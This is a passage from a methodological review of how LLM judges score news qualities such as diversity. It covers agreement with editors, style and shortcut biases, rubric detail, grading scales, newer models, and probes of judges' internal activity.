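They did not test that explanation, and they warn against treating the survey as the truth. Organisations may express different levels of concern in public and in a survey. Business associations sounded more worried in their submissions than in their survey answers, and public authorities sounded less worried. A careful human reader might have matched the survey no better than the model did. The study shows that near-perfect repeatability is not evidence of validity, but it does not show that the model misread the texts.

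Agreement with people is better evidence, but a judge can agree with them for the wrong reason. Pita argues that a model can reach the correct code by relying on a cue that often accompanies a quality but isn't part of it. For example, a judge that gave diversity points whenever an article contained the word "minority" would match the editors on some stories about ethnic minorities. But it would also give points to a story about a minority government, and none to the story about the Sami herders if that story never used the word.

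Such errors may affect some communities more than others. Pita describes a study by Ashwin and colleagues in which four models coded 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. On ten of 19 codes, the models' errors varied with characteristics of the people interviewed, such as whether they were refugees. A conventional model trained on the sociologists' codes had this problem on only one code, so the difficulty of the task doesn't explain the pattern. An overall correlation with editors could similarly hide that a judge recognised some neglected communities much better than others.

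Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested simple programs that used only the form of the answers, such as their length, on five public datasets used to validate judges. These programs reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels. On one dataset, choosing the shorter of two answers matched the label 59.7% of the time. High agreement on these datasets is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

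Agreement among models does not show whether they are right either. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three LLM judges scored legal reasoning about human rights cases. They agreed with one another more than three human annotators did, but the best judge's scores correlated only 0.33 with the annotators' average. The paper concludes that the judges followed a shared pattern of their own instead of human judgment. The models in the educator study also agreed with one another more than with people, yet the expert found their codes about as good as the human ones. Models that differ from human scorers in the same way, as in Mukherjee and colleagues' Indian-language data, are therefore not necessarily wrong.

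### A blind review of the diversity scores

A similar review could test whether Mel and Noir's models scored diversity too low. It would need extra precautions, because scores can reveal their source more easily than sets of codes. A reviewer who saw an average of 1.2 would know it came from the editors, so reviewers should compare a single editor's score with a single model's. The models usually scored diversity lower, so reviewers might learn to guess that the lower score came from a model. Adding some pairs from two editors or two models, and some articles that a model scored higher, would make guessing harder. The organisers should also remove the models' written reasons.

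At least three reviewers should work separately, and some should know the communities in the stories well. They should score each article themselves before seeing the two existing scores, so that neither influences their first reading. They should also be able to answer that both scores are defensible, or that neither is.

The instructions reviewers follow could decide the result, as they would for the story about Sami herders. Reviewers should therefore judge the pairs in two separate rounds, first with the editors' guide and then with the models' guide. Most reviewers should read the same English translation as the models, but some should see the original story, including any video.

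Reviewers should also mark the passages that support their score and record whether each one states or implies the relevant fact. Pita recommends a similar procedure for language models, which divides a quality into yes/no questions, requires a quoted passage for each answer, and combines the answers using an explicit rule. For diversity, the questions could include whether the story concerns an under-reported community and whether members of that community speak in it. However, Pita fits the rule to human codes, so the rule could reproduce the editors' mistakes. Fitting it to the blind reviewers' scores would reduce that risk.

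The possible causes of the models' low scores predict different results:

| Cause of the low scores | Expected preference of the reviewers |
|---|---|
| Models miss implied features | Editors' scores where diversity is implied, with little preference where it is stated |
| Editors and models followed different guides | Editors' scores under the editors' guide, models' scores under the models' guide |
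| Editors used information from outside the text | Models' scores for reviewers who see only the translation, editors' scores for those who see the original |
| Editors were too generous | Models' scores under either guide |

The existing 30 articles would be too few. The review would need about 200 decisive comparisons, ideally each on a different article, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 60–40 preference for the editors. To show that reviewers preferred the editors 60% of the time where diversity was implied but only 50% where it was stated, it would need nearly 400 comparisons of each kind.

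Some articles would remain ambiguous even with good instructions. Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range, counting every ambiguous text first as a "no" and then as a "yes". Suppose reviewers decided that nine of 30 articles clearly had some diversity content, 15 clearly had none and six were ambiguous. The share with diversity content would be between 30% and 50%. A model that credited ten articles and a panel of editors that credited 14 would both be within that range, although either could have credited the wrong articles.

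## Experiments that change the text, the rubric or the judge

An experiment can change one thing and hold the rest constant, which a comparison between criteria can't do. Researchers have changed the texts, the rubrics and the judges, but apparently never with the broadcasters' criteria, so their results are only indirect evidence about the news study.

### Rewriting the text

If a judge responds mainly to surface features, changing a text's style should affect its score more than changing its content. Wu and Aji tested this in *Style Over Substance*, first released in 2023. They found that judges put fluent style ahead of factual accuracy, according to *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

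Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, ran a larger experiment with 600 research ideas from conference papers. A language model rewrote each idea into several versions. Some changed only the style, by adding words, confidence or a visionary framing. Others changed the content, by removing the supporting substance, introducing a logical flaw or adding information. Four general-purpose judges gave the version with better content a higher score only 50% of the time. When the better version was written plainly and the worse one persuasively, they did so 55% of the time. Telling the judges to allow for style raised these figures only to 55% and 57%.

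Ties counted as failures, so a judge that gave most ideas the same score would do badly on this test even if it never preferred the worse version. A result of 50% therefore does not mean that the judges were guessing. Ties may also explain why a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters recognised better content less often than a version with four billion (51% against 86%, when neither saw background literature), although style affected the larger model's scores less.

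Ji and colleagues also measured how much restyling changed the scores. Their formula reduces to the absolute difference between the scores of the restyled version and a simple paraphrase, so it also counts random variation in a judge's scores as style bias. Clarity scores shifted the most, but some change there is reasonable because style can make an idea easier or harder to follow. The visionary framing is the rewrite closest to "forward looking" in the everyday sense, but the main results average it with the other styles.

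Chen and colleagues made much smaller edits, to claims that some evidence supported. Suppose the original claim is "The scheme may have cut heating bills in Northfield." One kind of edit broadens the claim, for example by replacing "Northfield" with "every city", and another makes it more certain, for example by deleting "may". Three people compared the versions without knowing which was the original, and the researchers kept an edit only if at least two agreed that it took the claim further beyond the evidence.

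Seven judges changed their verdicts on an average of 32% of these edits, compared with 5.5% of edits that altered only formatting, register or word order. They responded to 38% of the edits that widened a claim and 26% of those that made it more certain. The rate was lowest, at 21%, for edits that removed a hedge such as "may". The most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, still missed 44% of the edits that should have changed its verdict. Some judges may have detected a change without moving their score far enough to cross the researchers' cut-off.

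These edits all changed explicit wording, so judges can miss features that a text states outright. The experiment included no implied features, so it does not show whether judges miss those more often.

People do not always agree about such edits either. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), annotators disagreed on 40% of the edits to papers' conclusions, partly because they could not tell whether inserting a word like "significant" made the reasoning unsound.

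A weaker judge did worse even though the changes were larger. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a language model wrote one response that satisfied a rubric and another that violated it. Qwen2.5 7B changed its verdict in the right direction for 37.7% of 493 pairs and in the wrong direction for 17.8%. Tossing a coin for each response would give 25% in each direction.

Experiments can also rule out an apparent influence of style. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that length and style were the best visible predictors of where two Gemma judges' scores would differ. But shortening 24 of the texts by about a third changed the gap between the judges by only 0.02 standard deviations, and removing hedges and emphasis changed it by 0.04. Something in the content, which both edits preserved, must have caused most of the gap.

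### Changing what the judge can see

A judge may also score inaccurately because it lacks information that people have. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied what three judges saw on seven public benchmarks. What the judges saw mattered more than the choice of judge, even though the judges' prices differed by a factor of at least ten. In one test, a system revised its answers using feedback from a judge that couldn't see the material the answers had to respect. The revised answers were worse than the originals on instruction following and question answering.

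About a tenth of the source material gave the judge almost all the benefit. So if the broadcasters' editors relied on a story's video or on knowledge of the people in it, giving the judge a short note with the relevant facts might help more than switching to a better model. However, Kumar and colleagues did not test news or diversity.

### More detailed instructions

Mel and Noir hope to improve the scores by defining the complex criteria more clearly. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, tested how much such detail helps, using 34 criteria from eight collections of human ratings. They asked LLM judges to rate the text with three prompts. The first mentioned only quality, the second named the criterion, and the third gave the full rubric, which defined the criterion and usually each score. The table shows average Pearson correlations with human ratings.

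| Judge | General quality | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

Naming the criterion helped GPT-4, but the rubric added almost nothing. The rubric helped the two smallest models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral, more.

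Engagement criteria, such as empathy and surprise, gained most from the full rubric. On two collections of stories that people rated partly on such criteria, giving the judge the full rubric instead of only the criterion's name raised the average correlation from 0.27 to 0.34 on one and from 0.26 to 0.32 on the other.

Content criteria, which mostly concern how well a text reads, gained little, and the correlation for fluency stayed at 0.31. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, predicted human ratings of content better than the judges' scores did (0.51 against 0.44), even though it involves no instructions.

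Relevance criteria cover whether an answer suits the task, and integrity criteria cover whether it is consistent and logically sound. On both, extra instructions had limited effect on agreement with people, and the choice of model mattered more. On logical correctness, GPT-4's scores correlated with people's at 0.68 and Llama 3 70B's at 0.34. A full rubric could even reduce agreement, as it did on groundedness, where GPT-4's correlation fell from 0.365 to 0.318.

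These results give modest support to Mel and Noir's plan. Definitions seem to help most when a criterion is unusual, and the broadcasters' meaning of "forward looking" is unusual. A model given only the name would probably look for predictions instead of constructive responses to problems. But Mel and Noir's models already had longer definitions than the editors did, so giving models and editors the same definition may help more than adding more detail. Murugadoss and colleagues also tested only old models as judges.

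Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) ran a similar test in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, using ten recent reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. The models rated how positive or negative some sentences were and how toxic others were. The longest prompt added scoring principles, a reasoning procedure and worked examples to the basic instructions. It made no real difference to agreement with people on sentiment, where Krippendorff's α was already 0.96. On toxicity, α rose from 0.91 to 0.94, and the average size of a judge's overall bias fell from 0.21 to 0.12 points on a 1-to-7 scale.

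This experiment added examples and longer instructions together, so it can't show which of the two helped. In the tutoring study by Liu and colleagues, examples alone made a large difference.

Detailed prompts can also make judges stricter. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had the same models mark answers to difficult questions as right or wrong, with the correct answer in the prompt. With detailed prompts, the share of the judges' errors that came from accepting wrong answers fell by 28.9 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. A similar effect could have lowered the diversity scores from Mel and Noir's models, although marking answers against a key is a very different task. The judges' own majority verdicts also supplied most of the "correct" labels, which inflates their average accuracy of 96.5%.

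### Checklists and single overall scores

A checklist replaces one broad question with several narrow ones. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a model wrote five to eight specific requirements for each biomedical research question, and judges marked whether an answer met each one fully, partly or not at all. The rank correlation between judges was 0.82 with the checklist, up from 0.35 when they scored broad qualities. The study had not yet compared the scores with those of human experts, so the checklist may have made the judges more consistent without making their scores more accurate. The broadcasters' diversity checklist could have the same effect, since judges that applied it perfectly would all give the story about Sami herders 3 out of 5.

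*Judge Anything* (2025) compared judges with people on tasks involving images, audio and video as well as text. Checklists generally brought judges' scores closer to people's when judges rated one output at a time. They did not help when judges chose between two outputs, and sometimes made the choices worse. The paper suggests that some checklist items were irrelevant to the particular comparison. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026) notes that researchers know too little about how the two approaches compare across different fields.

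LLM judges can do well when someone else has already divided a quality into parts. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) studied students' written answers in economics and medical education. On 91 of 103 criteria, replacing one human rater with a language model did not lower agreement within the group. The total score was the sum of the criterion scores, so no model had to form an overall impression. The study cites Emirtekin and Özarslan, who found that models have more difficulty with an overall score than with separate criteria, whereas people find the overall score easier. If that holds for news, editors who rely on overall impressions and models that count features would each be using the method they are better at, and their scores would differ as a result.

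### The grading scale

Li and colleagues had 12 graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They compared the average human score with the average model score using the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement.

| Collection | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B (similarity of sentences) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| ToxiGen (toxicity) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
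| MoralChoice (moral decisions) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| SummEval (news summaries) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench (chatbot answers) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| All items together | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |

The scale from 0 to 5 gave the best agreement overall and on four of the six collections. Each collection had only 25 items, so some of these differences are probably noise, and the overall lead of 0.013 over the scale from 0 to 100 is very small. The type of task affected agreement much more than the scale did. No scale brought agreement on news summaries close to agreement on sentence similarity.

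The broadcasters already use a scale from 0 to 5, so this result gives them no reason to change it. However, their guide allows only whole points, while Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale. That difference may explain why Vaugrante and Hagendorff found instead that finer scales worked slightly better. After conversion to a common scale, their judges' scores were off by an average of 0.44 points on the scales from 0 to 1 and 0 to 100, and 0.55 points on the two coarser ones. Rounding to whole numbers could account for most of this gap.

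On a scale from −3 to 3, judges gave sentences higher toxicity ratings than people did, by about 0.31 points after conversion. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think the judges read 0 as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint between harmless and extremely toxic.

### Newer models

Mel and Noir's models date from 2024, so some of the gap may have closed. *JudgeProfile*, a study of 21 models by researchers at Meta and three universities, gives a partial comparison. The models chose the better of two answers, and the researchers compared their choices with existing labels, most of which came from people.

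| Judge | Parameters | Choices that matched the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 67.2% |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 71.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 27 billion | 70.8% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 27 billion | 71.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 397 billion | 69.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 72.7% |

Newer versions did slightly better, but the largest Qwen model did worse than one about a fifteenth of its size. The labels record overall choices, so they cannot show whether newer models improved more on some criteria than on others.

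The recent models that Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested were still less accurate on toxicity than on sentiment. When rating toxicity, 83% of the combinations of model, prompt and scale were off by more than half a point on average, compared with 3% for sentiment. People also agreed less on toxicity, with an α of 0.68 against 0.86. But the reference scores averaged ratings from 15 people for toxicity and ten for sentiment, so by the Spearman–Brown formula their reliability would be about 0.97 for toxicity and 0.98 for sentiment. Noise in the human averages therefore explains little of the difference in the models' accuracy.

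Giving recent models more time to reason may not help. When they marked answers as right or wrong, reducing their reasoning effort from medium to low changed neither their accuracy nor their strictness. Nobody seems to have tested this for criteria that depend on implied meaning, where extra reasoning might matter more.

### Information inside the judge

A model may give a low score because it failed to detect a quality, or because it detected the quality but did not reflect it in the score. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of two judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, just before they scored each news summary in SummEval. They used a sparse autoencoder to break that activity down into features, only a few of which are active at once.

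For each criterion, they picked out the features whose activity differed between summaries that experts had rated highly and those rated poorly. They then trained a probe, a simple statistical model, on 1,280 summaries to predict the experts' ratings from a few dozen of these features, and tested it on the other 320. The table gives agreement with the experts, measured by Krippendorff's α.

| Criterion | Gemma's score | Probe on Gemma | Qwen's score | Probe on Qwen |
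|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.60 |

The probes usually agreed with experts more closely than the judges' own scores did, and the difference was very large on fluency. Fluency is a surface property of the text, since it concerns whether sentences are well formed. The judges' rubric asked for text with no formatting problems, and every summary was in lower case. If the judges marked all the summaries down for this, α would be low even if they ranked them well. A probe trained on experts' ratings would correct that offset.

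This makes the comparison uneven, because the probes were trained on experts' ratings, while the judges' scores were never adjusted to match them. A fairer test would use the same 1,280 ratings to fit a simple correction to the judges' scores, then compare the corrected scores with the probes' predictions. Summaries of the same article could also appear in both the training and test sets, so a probe might have learned which articles tended to have good summaries.

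The features are hard to interpret. Existing descriptions of Gemma's features mention numbers and computer code, not coherence or fluency. Features that failed the researchers' test for tracking quality still predicted coherence almost as well as those that passed, reaching an α of 0.62 for Gemma. The experiment therefore shows that a model's internal activity contains useful information about quality that its score may not convey, but not that the model understands the criterion as an expert does.

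*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) changed the tone, confidence or attribution of answers without changing their content. It found that the resulting bias was concentrated along one direction in the judge's internal activity. Researchers can influence the judge's scores by adjusting its activity along that direction.

### Noticing an attribute and valuing it

Two judges can notice the same things in a text and still disagree about its quality. To study this, *JudgeProfile* used 50,013 pairs of answers and asked the 21 models which answer was better overall and, in separate questions, which had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, empathy or specificity. It asked each attribute question with the answers in both orders and normally counted the result only if the model chose the same answer both times.

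In one pair, the answers recommended different home workouts. All 19 models in the main analysis judged answer B more specific, and all 18 that answered consistently judged answer A more insightful. But overall, 8 preferred A and 11 preferred B.

The researchers describe such choices with a formula:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + Σ wₖdₖ))

Here dₖ is 1 if answer A has more of attribute k, −1 if answer B does and 0 if the result is unclear. The weight wₖ reflects how much the attribute affects the model's choice, and b is a general leaning towards A or B. Suppose b is 0 and one judge gives insight a weight of 1.5 and specificity a weight of 0.5. For the workout answers, the sum is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the chance that it prefers A is 73%. A judge with these weights swapped would prefer A only 27% of the time, even though both judges noticed the same attributes.

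People also agreed more on individual attributes than on overall choices. Seven people compared 23 selected pairs of answers overall and on two or three attributes each. On the 21 pairs the researchers chose because models disagreed, two people made the same overall choice 58% of the time but agreed on 93% of the attribute comparisons. Because the researchers hand-picked the pairs, these results can't show how common the pattern is.

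The published 86% agreement between models counts only the attribute questions on which both models gave a consistent result. When two models preferred different answers, only about 22% of the attribute questions met that condition. If "no clear difference" counts as a third possible result, the average kappa is 0.43 for attributes and 0.49 for overall choices, so models agreed less about attributes than about which answer was better. They often disagreed about whether the answers differed on an attribute at all. That disagreement matters more for a newsroom, because a diversity score depends first on whether a judge finds anything relevant in the story.

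The researchers then tried to steer the judges by keeping each model's attribute judgments and learning new weights from the existing labels. This raised average agreement with the labels from 66.5% to 72.0% on pairs not used for training, and all 21 models improved. Part of the gain came from one collection with obvious differences in style. Without that collection, the gain was 4.0 percentage points.

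A formula that set the weights of the six most important attributes directly did better than a rubric describing the same six in the prompt on three of four models, and about as well on the fourth. The formula also did better than fine-tuning on all four models when only 256 labels per collection were available, but fine-tuning on all the labels did better than the formula on three.

A newsroom could use this method by asking a model narrow questions about each story and learning from editors' scores how much weight to give each answer. This would help when the model detects that a story quotes people the news often ignores but gives that too little weight. Changing the weights would not help if the model fails to detect those people at all.

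### Support for the explanations

These experiments strengthen the case that instructions and scoring habits affect how strict a judge is. Longer prompts changed the kind of errors judges made, and one line about formatting may have ruined the fluency scores. The JudgeProfile results also make it more plausible that models and editors weigh the same features differently. The experiments somewhat weaken the idea that clearer definitions alone would close the gap, because strong models gained little from them on most types of criterion. They also somewhat weaken the idea that judges are reliable on whatever a text states outright, since judges often failed to respond when "may" was removed from a claim.

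Mel and Noir's explanation, that models miss what a text only implies, remains untested. Nobody seems to have measured how scores change when a sentence is added that states a quality the text only implied. For example, one version of the Harbour Street item could add "The closure will be hardest on elderly and disabled patients." Another could add an irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as one about the year the clinic opened, to check whether extra length alone affects the score. Editors and models would score both versions and the original for diversity.

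If models miss implied hardship, the first sentence should raise their scores more than the editors' scores, and the second should not. The researchers should repeat the test with the editors' guide, which doesn't require specific mentions of disadvantage. They should also ask each model separately whether the original item suggests that some patients will suffer more than others. If a model answers "yes" but scores the item 0, it detected the hardship but did not count it in the score.
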